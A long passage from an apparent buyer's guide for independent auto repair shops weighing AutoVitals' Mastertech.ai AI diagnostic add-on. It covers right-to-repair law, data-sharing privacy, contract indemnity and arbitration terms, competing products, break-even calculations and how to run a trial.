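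But some repairs require more than documents. A technician may need the carmaker's software to make a new control module work with the car, and nothing AutoVitals lists for Mastertech.ai would do that. Wiens and colleagues estimate that about one in five repairs at independent shops needs such software. In their survey, 88 percent of mechanics had turned away a repair in the past year because they lacked it. The three work for organizations that campaign for repair rights, and mechanics with software trouble may have been keener to answer, so the true share could be lower.

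### Right-to-repair law

Right-to-repair laws are meant to let owners choose who repairs their property. Faegre Drinker's *Unlocking the Right to Repair* (2026) counted 13 states with some kind of right-to-repair law in July, but only Massachusetts and Maine had one for cars.

Both states are trying to decide who can use the data that newer cars transmit wirelessly. *Vehicle Repair*, a report by the US Government Accountability Office, explains that this data goes straight to the carmaker, which might not share it with independent shops. Massachusetts voters approved a law in 2020 that requires carmakers to give owners and independent shops direct access to the data through a standard, open system. The carmakers' trade association argues that federal vehicle-safety law overrides it.

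*Automotive Right to Repair Proceeds Cautiously While Awaiting First Circuit Decision* (Bigelow and Wilson, 2026) reported on August 24 that a federal appeals court had heard the case in February but had not yet ruled. The judges had suggested mediation, but the state's attorney general refused. Maine voters passed a similar law in 2023, and the state has since given carmakers until September 1, 2027, to provide the access. The trade association is challenging that law too.

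In Congress, supporters of a national right-to-repair law have had to accept a weaker bill. Their original bill covered wireless data, but the version a House committee approved 48 to 1 in May doesn't require carmakers to share it, according to Collision Repair Mag's *Right to Repair* (2026). It would turn parts of existing voluntary agreements into law and let the Federal Trade Commission enforce them. For vehicles under 14,000 pounds, those parts come from a 2014 agreement between carmakers and independent repair groups, according to SEMA News' *U.S. House Committee Advances Legislation to Enact Right-to-Repair Provisions* (2026).

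Even the weaker version will probably have to wait. Stratmann (2026), in *Trump backs the freedom to fix. Now Congress must act*, urged lawmakers to add it to a large transportation bill before December 11, when temporary highway funding runs out. But Davis (2026), in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*, wrote on November 6 that the full House had never voted on the transportation bill and was unlikely to do so in the fewer than 20 working days it had left.

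None of this puts Mastertech.ai's manuals at immediate risk, because the court cases are about data from the car and the product relies mainly on documents that carmakers already publish. A stronger law wouldn't necessarily help AutoVitals, because a shop's right to read a procedure doesn't give a software company the right to copy it into a product. AutoVitals would still need licenses for that. The laws could matter more if AutoVitals later wants to feed a car's live readings into the chat.

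### Joining and leaving Shop Connect

In return, shops share their own repair orders through Shop Connect. A shop joins the program by signing the Agreement, with no separate opt-in. It can leave at any time by email, and AutoVitals then has 30 days to remove the shop's data from the program.

AutoVitals promises to remove names, contact details, VINs and invoice amounts before sharing a repair order. Other shops see the concern, cause and correction, the type of car, and the parts and labor. They see this only in the Mastertech app, while looking for help with a diagnosis or with what a repair requires.

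A shop that leaves the program keeps its subscription, apparently at the same price, but the product probably becomes less useful. Only participating shops can see the shared data, so a shop that opts out would probably keep the manuals but lose access to repairs from other shops.

Shops that bought Mastertech.ai before the acquisition may want to check whether they are enrolled in Shop Connect. Under the terms, a shop is enrolled when it signs an AutoVitals Agreement, and these earlier customers may never have signed one. AutoVitals has told them that they can carry on as before, but did not mention Shop Connect.

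The deletion rules differ slightly depending on how a shop leaves. If it opts out, AutoVitals removes its shared data "from the Program". If its subscription ends, AutoVitals deletes the shared data, again within 30 days, unless the shop has agreed in writing to let it stay. Neither rule mentions the original repair orders, which still contain names, or any AI model that AutoVitals may have trained on the data. A shop may want to check whether the Agreement it signs already contains the written consent.

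### Why a small shop might want to share

A single shop sees very few examples of an unusual fault. Suppose a certain wiring fault turns up at an average shop once in 50 years, and the database holds three years of repair orders. If the faults occur independently, the chance that *n* shops have at least one example between them is:

P(at least one) = 1 − e^(−n × 0.02 × 3)

| Shops sharing | Examples expected | Chance of at least one |
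|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 6% |
| 20 | 1.2 | 70% |
| 200 | 12 | over 99.9% |

A shop searching only its own repair orders for a rare fault would almost certainly find nothing. If 200 shops shared their records, it could expect to find about a dozen examples, enough to suggest where to test first. The gain is smaller for a common fault, because the shop already has plenty of its own records.

Some shops gain more than others from sharing repair orders. One that has specialized in Subarus for 20 years would contribute many good diagnoses and might learn little from general repair shops, while a competitor across town could benefit from its experience just by paying for a subscription. A two-person general shop would contribute fewer diagnoses and has much more to learn.

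AutoVitals hasn't disclosed the size of the database, so a shop can't tell which row of the table is closest to the truth. The shop could ask how many shops participate, or search for five difficult faults it has already solved and see how many similar repairs come up.

### What removing names and VINs protects

Removing the VIN makes most customers much harder to identify. Someone with the VIN could match the repair to the car's CARFAX report or a sales listing and perhaps work out who owned the car. Without it, a record of new brake pads on a 2015 Toyota Corolla could belong to any of a great many people.

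The protection is much weaker for a rare car. Suppose a participating shop repairs a 1994 Jaguar XJ12, the only one in the county. The shared record includes the year, model and engine, and the summary reads, "Overheats when towing horse trailer. Replaced radiator." A technician at a nearby shop who looks up the model may know whose car it is, even though AutoVitals has removed everything it promised to remove.

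The harm in this case would usually be small, because few people mind others knowing about their car's radiator. But the record could embarrass the owner if they are trying to sell the Jaguar and have told buyers that it never overheats. Summaries can also include more personal details that customers tell advisors. For example, "Stalls on the way to dialysis" reveals information about somebody's health even without a name.

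AutoVitals says it will combine the data from all participating shops and never make an individual shop identifiable. Combining works well for common cars like Corollas, because each repair is one of many, but it can't hide the only repair in the database on a 1994 Jaguar XJ12. The records that other shops would most like to see, of unusual faults on unusual cars, are therefore also the easiest to recognize.

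The terms set a minimum number of shops only for regional labor figures. AutoVitals may show average labor hours for a state or region if it has at least five participating shops. Those shops don't all need to have done the repair, so if only one of the five has ever replaced an XJ12 radiator, the regional average could be that shop's own hours.

Even if all five have done the job, an owner of several shops could work out a competitor's figure. Suppose the average is 3.0 hours, with each shop counting equally, and one company owns four of the shops, which average 2.8 hours. The fifth shop's figure is then:

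(5 × 3.0) − (4 × 2.8) = 3.8 hours

Knowing that a competitor spends 3.8 hours on a radiator isn't very useful without its prices, which AutoVitals removes. Still, AutoVitals could easily improve its rule by requiring that at least five shops have done the particular repair and withholding any record from a car model with only a handful of examples.

AutoVitals also has to receive the names and VINs before it can remove them. The terms don't specify when it removes them or whether it keeps the originals, and they refer shops to its general privacy policy. They don't require a shop to tell its customers about Shop Connect, so the shop should check its own privacy notice and state law before sending in customer records.

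### Who pays if something goes wrong

AutoVitals provides the platform and the shared data "as is", with no promise of accuracy, and accepts no liability for damage from using them, as far as the law allows. These disclaimers are common in software contracts. The shop's duty to indemnify AutoVitals, meaning to cover its losses and legal costs, deserves more attention.

Suppose the chat gives a fuel-line procedure but leaves out the step that releases the pressure. The technician follows it, fuel sprays onto a hot engine, and the fire does $30,000 of damage to the customer's car. The customer sues both the shop and AutoVitals, which spends $20,000 on lawyers. Under the terms, the shop couldn't recover the $30,000 from AutoVitals. AutoVitals could also ask the shop to repay the $20,000, because the indemnity covers claims arising from a shop's "reliance on inaccurate or incomplete information",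 even when the information came from Mastertech.ai.

The same two clauses apply to privacy. AutoVitals disclaims liability for errors in removing personal details, and the shop must indemnify it against claims arising from the shop's participation in Shop Connect. If AutoVitals left a customer's name in a shared record and the customer sued, AutoVitals could ask the shop to pay. A court might refuse to make the shop pay for AutoVitals' own mistake, but the wording doesn't rule it out. An owner should show the clause to the shop's insurer, since a policy that covers bad repairs may not cover another company's legal bills.

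Under the terms, an unhappy shop's only remedy is to stop using the product, which may not end its payments. AutoVitals sells its Agreements only for 12 or 24 months and asks for at least 30 days' written notice from a shop that doesn't want to renew. It fixes the price for the initial period but can change the terms of use at any time, and a shop accepts the new terms by continuing to use the product.

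Disputes go to binding arbitration in Delaware, which means a private arbitrator decides the case instead of a court. A California shop with a $3,000 complaint could spend more on travel and fees than it hopes to win. A shop can opt out of arbitration by writing to AutoVitals within 30 days of first agreeing to the terms. It could then go to court, but Delaware law and the limits on liability would still apply.

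The 30 days may start earlier than an owner expects, because using the product counts towards accepting the terms. If a Mastertech.ai customer logged in on July 15, AutoVitals could argue that the period ended on August 14. Opting out of arbitration doesn't take a shop out of Shop Connect, so an owner who wants to avoid both would need to ask to opt out of both.

### Questions to put in writing

A salesperson may have reassuring answers to all of this. AutoVitals records most sales calls and offers to check the recordings if a customer believes a representative misdescribed the contract. But the terms treat themselves, the signed Agreement and any legal notices on the platform as the whole deal, so a promise made on the phone or in an email may not count. The shop should ask for the important answers in the Agreement itself:

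1. May we use Mastertech.ai commercially to repair customers' cars, and may we give customers copies of carmakers' schedules and bulletins?
2. Which makes and model years does it cover, how soon do new bulletins appear, and can we cancel if a make we depend on disappears?
3. How many shops share data in Shop Connect, and what exactly do we lose if we opt out?
4. When do you remove names and VINs, and how many similar records must there be before you show one from a rare car?
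5. When we leave, will you also delete our original repair orders, and what happens to any AI model trained on them?
6. Will you accept responsibility for your own errors in removing personal details, and take claims caused by wrong information in Mastertech.ai out of our indemnity?
7. On what date does our 30-day period for opting out of arbitration begin, and will you confirm that you have received our notice?
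8. If you change the terms during our contract, can we leave without paying for the remaining months?

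## Deciding whether a shop should buy the add-on

Even if AutoVitals answers all eight questions well, a shop may have no use for Mastertech.ai. Before asking for a demonstration, the owner should work out what the shop lacks and what it already pays for.

### What the shop lacks

An owner can learn a lot in an afternoon by reviewing last month's diagnostic jobs, especially the comebacks, and writing down what delayed each one.

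If technicians lost time looking for procedures and wiring diagrams, almost any subscription to carmakers' documents will help, with or without AI. If they had the test plan but skipped the tests, more software will do little, and the owner should first ask whether the shop allows enough paid time for diagnosis. If nobody in the shop had seen the fault before, other shops' records or a phone call to someone who has seen it may help. If cars sat waiting for a carmaker's programming software, Mastertech.ai can't help.

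At the front desk, advisors may forget to mention overdue services, or spend half an hour on an estimate and still leave out a needed gasket. A shop with a first-rate diagnostician and a disorganized front desk might want Mastertech.ai mainly for its maintenance list, but it would also be paying for wiring diagrams it may already have.

### What the shop already pays for

AutoVitals has not published a price for Mastertech.ai, so the best guide is what similar products cost. ALLDATA's *Technology Solutions for Automotive Repair* lists carmakers' repair information at $209 a month. For another $59, technicians can call a hotline staffed by ASE-certified Master Technicians, and the two together cost $254.60 as a package. Access on phones and tablets is $39 more. These are annual subscriptions that shops pay monthly. ALLDATA has offered 15 percent off the repair information, which lowers its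 price to about $178.

Some of what Mastertech.ai includes is cheap to buy separately. Autoflow, which also sells software to repair shops, charges $20 a month for a connection to MOTOR's data. Tekmetric's shop management system starts at $199 a month, and shops can pay month to month.

A shop with Tekmetric's cheapest plan and ALLDATA's repair information pays $408 a month before it buys any inspection software. Suppose Mastertech.ai costs $300 a month (an invented figure). Adding it would raise the shop's bill by $300, to $708, or by only $91 if the shop could then drop ALLDATA.

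The owner should check coverage before canceling ALLDATA. ALLDATA claims to cover 95 percent of vehicles on the road, with models back to 1982, while AutoVitals has published no such figure for Mastertech.ai. Looking up the shop's last 50 repaired cars in both products would show whether Mastertech.ai can replace ALLDATA. Canceling would also end the shop's access to ALLDATA's library team, which looks for missing documents and usually replies within 30 minutes.

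### How the alternatives compare

ALLDATA, Identifix and Mitchell 1 have sold repair information for decades, and all three have large collections of past repairs. ALLDATA added AI to its diagnostic product this year. According to ALLDATA's *What's New* (2026), the product, Diagnostic Intelligence, became available in April. In May, users became able to enter several trouble codes at once, and the AI began offering three ready-made follow-up questions. ALLDATA Europe (2026) requires shops to have an active repair information subscription to use Diagnostic Intelligence.

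Identifix belongs to Solera, where AutoVitals' chief executive once worked. Its main product, Direct-Hit, combines a hotline with a collection of repairs that technicians have confirmed. In May, Solera announced in *Identifix’s Direct-Hit Mobile Brings OEM Repair Manuals to the Bay* (2026) that technicians could also read carmakers' manuals in the Direct-Hit mobile app. Mitchell 1 sells a similar product, ProDemand, and a collection of past repairs, SureTrack.

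Bosch is adding an AI assistant to its scan tool software. AftermarketInsight's *Bosch adds AI assistant to its diagnostic software* reports that the assistant will arrive with an update at the end of 2026, at no extra cost for shops on the Advanced and Master packages. S&P Global describes Super Technician, an assistant that Bosch demonstrated in November 2025 and that uses the company's worldwide records of repair problems and solutions. The two may be the same assistant under different names.

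AutoQuoteIQ comes from AutoTechIQ, a company that AutoVitals' founder, Uwe Kleinschmidt, later started. It doesn't help a technician diagnose a lean code. Its estimates start from the inspection findings, according to AftermarketInsight's *AutotechIQ launches AutoQuoteIQ to streamline repair estimating with AI*.

| Product | What it draws on, by the seller's own figures | Where staff use it | Published price |
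|---|---|---|---|
| Mastertech.ai | Carmakers' documents, MOTOR labor guides, CARFAX, repair orders from an undisclosed number of shops | Its own app, or a tab in AutoVitals for some shops | None |
| ALLDATA Diagnostic Intelligence | Carmakers' documents, millions of probable causes, over 100,000 verified or suggested repairs | A website, starting from a code or symptom | $209 a month for the repair information it builds on; none for the product itself |
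| Identifix Direct-Hit | Carmakers' manuals, over 3 million confirmed fixes, MOTOR guides, a hotline | Computer or phone | None on its main page |
| Mitchell 1 ProDemand with SureTrack | Carmakers' information, fixes derived from over 1 billion repair records | Alongside Mitchell 1's management system, Manager SE | None on its product page |
| Bosch's assistant | Bosch's diagnostic software | In that software, from the end of 2026 | No extra cost on two packages |
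| AutoQuoteIQ | Inspection findings, the shop's history, millions of work orders | Between the inspection and the estimate | None found |

The companies count different things, so a shop can't rank the products by database size, even though Mitchell 1's figure is by far the largest. A billion repair records must include many oil changes. A confirmed fix is worth more than an ordinary repair record if someone actually checked that the repair worked.

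The technician needs enough useful records for one fault on one engine. ALLDATA counts about 44,000 combinations of vehicle and engine. If Identifix's 3 million fixes were spread evenly over 44,000 combinations, each combination would have about 68 fixes for everything that can go wrong with it. Popular cars will have far more, and rare ones may have none. The five solved faults that a shop might use to test Shop Connect would also work well for comparing these products.

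One disadvantage of Mastertech.ai for the lean code is that the technician apparently has to type in the readings. Modern Tire Dealer's *What's New in Vehicle Diagnostic Equipment?* (2026) describes AI tools that can combine trouble codes and live data with repair information, though the technician still has to verify the cause. The older information companies are also moving onto scan tools. ALLDATA has a link with Autel's tablets, and TOPDON USA agreed in July to put Direct-Hit on a series of its scan tools (TOPDON USA, 2026).

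Mastertech.ai's advantage is its range, from diagnosis to the draft estimate, but other products do some of the same work. ALLDATA includes service intervals and a simple estimating tool with its repair information, and Mitchell 1's management system reminds advisors of work customers have put off.

### Whether it pays for itself

Suppose a shop does 60 diagnoses a month and Mastertech.ai saves 10 minutes on each, or 10 hours in all. The shop manages to sell 40 percent of those hours, and makes a gross profit of $100 on each hour it sells. The subscription costs $300. All these figures are invented, so an owner should replace them with the shop's own:

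Monthly result = (diagnoses × minutes saved ÷ 60 × share sold × profit per hour) − subscription − (extra comebacks × cost of each)

With no extra comebacks, the result is (60 × 10 ÷ 60 × 0.40 × $100) − $300 = $100.

If the software leads to one extra comeback that costs the shop $250, the $100 gain becomes a $150 loss. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | If it turns out worse | Monthly result | If it turns out better | Monthly result |
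|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of the saved time sold | 0% | −$300 | 80% | +$500 |
| 10 minutes saved per diagnosis | 5 minutes | −$100 | 15 minutes | +$300 |
| No change in comebacks | One more | −$150 | One fewer | +$350 |
| $300 subscription | $400 | $0 | $200 | +$200 |
| $100 gross profit per hour | $80 | +$20 | $120 | +$180 |

Whether the add-on is worth buying depends mostly on how much of the saved time the shop can sell, which has very little to do with the software. A shop with a two-week wait for appointments can use the time to bring in the next car sooner, while a shop with empty bays would be adding ten hours to those it already can't sell.

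Even a busy shop may struggle to reach 40 percent, because the time comes in small pieces. If four technicians share those 10 hours over 21 working days, each gains about seven minutes a day, which is too little for a brake job. Larger pieces, such as an hour saved on one awkward electrical fault, are easier to use.

Avoiding one comeback a month is worth as much as saving another six minutes on every diagnosis, and one extra comeback about every ten weeks would cancel the original $100 gain. The time saved and the number of comebacks are also connected, because a technician who skips the smoke test will look 10 minutes faster but may miss a fault that brings the car back.

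Time savings are only part of the sales pitch. If the shop makes $70 gross profit on a brake-fluid change (another invented figure), five extra changes a month would pay for the subscription even if the software saved no time. This may be why AutoVitals puts overdue services first. An owner should count only the changes that the cars needed, because otherwise customers are paying for the software by buying unnecessary work.

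Saving money by dropping another subscription can matter as much as any of the factors above. If Mastertech.ai replaced the $209 ALLDATA subscription, every result in the table would improve by $209, and the shop would be $59 ahead even in a month with one extra comeback.

### What the takeover changes for a buyer

AutoVitals plans to use Mastertech.ai as "a foundation for future AI innovations" on its own platform, so its programmers will probably spend most of their time on the version inside AutoVitals. The separate app could fall behind even if it keeps running for years.

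The takeover may also affect which other programs Mastertech.ai works with. As an independent company, it had good reason to work with whatever inspection software a shop used, but AutoVitals has less reason to improve the product for shops that use Autoflow.

AutoVitals has a similar problem because its software depends on management systems that other companies own. Some owners of such systems, including Mitchell 1, ALLDATA and Identifix, also sell repair information that competes with Mastertech.ai.

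The data that two programs exchange matters more than whether a salesperson calls them "integrated." Mitchell 1 offers outside software companies two kinds of connection to ProDemand. The simpler one lets the other program open ProDemand at the right car but sends nothing back. The fuller one lets the user pick parts and labor in a small ProDemand window and sends them to the other program. As AutoVitals describes it, the Mastertech tab resembles the simpler kind. During a demonstration, the advisor should ask the salesperson to move one part and its labor time from the chat into an estimate.

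Price is harder to predict. ALLDATA's *Account Support* quotes a contract clause that limits increases to 6 percent a year. At that rate, a $209 subscription could reach about $249 after three years. AutoVitals fixes its price only for the initial period, so a shop that expects to rely on Mastertech.ai should ask for a similar limit on renewals.

AutoVitals could also be sold, because private equity firms such as its investor Tritium Partners usually sell their investments within several years. The terms let AutoVitals transfer the contract to another company but don't let a shop do the same. An owner who hopes to sell the shop soon should find out whether a buyer could take over the subscription and, if not, who would pay for the remaining months.

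Relying on one supplier becomes a serious risk when a shop uses the same company for inspections, diagnosis, maintenance recommendations and its website, because a dispute over one bill could affect all four. Before signing, the shop should confirm that it can drop Mastertech.ai and keep using the inspection service, and that it can export its inspection photos and notes in a format another program can read.

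### Other takeovers in repair software

AutoVitals is one of several companies that have bought AI for vehicle repair, but most of the others serve trucks. The most similar deal is Fullbay's purchase of Pitstop, since Fullbay also had repair shops as customers before it bought the AI. AftermarketInsight's *AI solutions firm Fullbay acquires AI predictive maintenance firm Pitstop* reports that Fullbay, which sells management software to heavy-duty repair shops, will build Pitstop's predictions into its platform and use more than ten years of its own repair data.

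Bosch's planned purchase of Uptake, announced in March 2026, is aimed at commercial fleets. Diesel Laptops bought Preteckt to monitor trucks remotely, according to Fleet Maintenance's *Diesel Laptops acquires Preteckt for remote vehicle monitoring*. The merger of Repairify and Opus IVS is more relevant to independent car shops, since both companies help shops scan and program cars through remote technicians. A shop whose cars sit waiting for programming has more use for that kind of service than for Mastertech.ai.

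The truck deals are weak evidence of how well Mastertech.ai will work, because fleets have much more data on each vehicle. Brian Silva of Uptake told S&P Global that one fleet had nearly 8,000 faults per vehicle a year, which AI could reduce to between 5 and 10 that needed action. A fleet manager needs help deciding which warnings to ignore. The driver with the lean code has one fault code, and her technician needs help finding its cause with data from perhaps two visits a year.

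### One system or separate tools

The main argument for a single system is that it saves work. If an advisor writes 60 estimates a month and spends three minutes copying parts and labor times into each, the copying takes three hours, with a chance of a wrong part number every time. A single system could also show the technician's test results beside the estimate, so the advisor knows whether anyone has confirmed the cause. New employees also have fewer programs to learn.

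Another company, Autograff, launched ShopOS in October, a management system with AI built in from the start for running the whole shop, from scheduling to repair orders (Autograff, 2026). S&P Global expects repair businesses to move towards systems in which diagnosis, scheduling, parts ordering and billing work together.

With separate tools, a shop can use the best manuals with the best inspection software, replace either one without retraining everybody, and cancel a disappointing product without disrupting the rest of its work. Copying information between tools by hand also has a small benefit, because an advisor who types a $400 sensor into an estimate may stop and ask whether the technician tested it. If one click adds the sensor from the chat to the estimate, the shop needs another step where someone has to ask that question.

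For now, the case for separate tools is stronger, because there is no sign that the chat's answer can be transferred to the estimate, where most of the copying happens. That could change quickly if AutoVitals adds this feature.

### What to measure, and when to cancel

The shop can start with the 50-job test, which costs little and may be enough to rule out the add-on if the tool does badly. After that, a trial on live jobs should measure the minutes from reading the code to confirming the cause, the number of comebacks, how many overdue services the advisor had to remove after talking to the customer, and how often technicians open the software.

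A short trial can't measure everything. Suppose diagnosis times typically vary by about 40 minutes either side of the average, and the shop decides by coin toss which jobs use the tool. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true saving of 10 minutes, it would need about:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 40² ÷ 10² ≈ 250 jobs in each group

At 60 diagnoses a month, this takes more than eight months. Comebacks are much harder to measure. If 3 jobs in 60 normally come back, the shop would need about 3,100 jobs in each group to detect a rise to 4 in 60, which would take more than eight years. But in the example, that one extra comeback a month is the difference between the shop making and losing money.

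The shop should therefore look into each comeback. Someone can open the saved chat, read the suggestions, and check whether the technician tested the cause before fitting the part. If not, the shop should enforce that test before blaming the software. If the technician did test it, but used a procedure or specification from the chat that was for the wrong engine, the software is at fault.

It helps to write down the reasons for canceling before the trial begins, while nobody has a decision to defend. With the figures in the example, a shop might cancel if the tool saves clearly less than the break-even seven and a half minutes per diagnosis, or if the renewal price goes above $400. It might also cancel if technicians use the tool on fewer than one diagnosis in four after three months, or if the tool stops covering a make the shop depends on. Many owners would cancel if the tool gave a procedure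 for the wrong engine a second time.

AutoVitals' shortest contract is 12 months, so a $300-a-month subscription commits the shop to $3,600. The owner should ask for a trial before signing, or for the right to cancel after 90 days. The owner should also put the deadline for giving notice in the calendar.

### Three kinds of buyer

Current AutoVitals customers have the most to gain eventually, but little reason to hurry. A busy shop that can use the new tab could reasonably buy now if it has no good repair information and can get a trial. Other AutoVitals customers should compare Mastertech.ai with ALLDATA or Direct-Hit as they would any outside product. Any shop that buys should pay only for the features it can use on the day it signs. In the break-even example, waiting six months would cost the shop $600 in missed gains, and by then AutoVitals may have released the maintenance features and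 a price.

A current Mastertech.ai customer doesn't need to do anything about the product itself, and its saved chats are better evidence than a demonstration. The owner can go through the last 20 with the technicians and ask which chats changed what they did. If the product is worth its price, the owner should ask AutoVitals for a renewal price in writing and at least six months' warning before it retires the separate app. Buying AutoVitals' inspection software to get the tab makes sense only if the shop also wants the inspections.

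A shop that uses neither AutoVitals nor Mastertech.ai has the most options. It should first find out whether it can still buy Mastertech.ai alone, since AutoVitals has promised that option only to existing customers. If AutoVitals requires both products, the shop would also have to change how it inspects cars and writes reports, which is a lot of disruption just to get a diagnostic chat. If the shop mainly lacks manuals and someone to ask about strange faults, ALLDATA's $254.60 package provides both, including a person on the phone. If the technicians are doing well and only the estimates are slow, the owner could start with a demonstration of AutoQuoteIQ or spend a weekend tidying up the canned jobs in the shop's current system.
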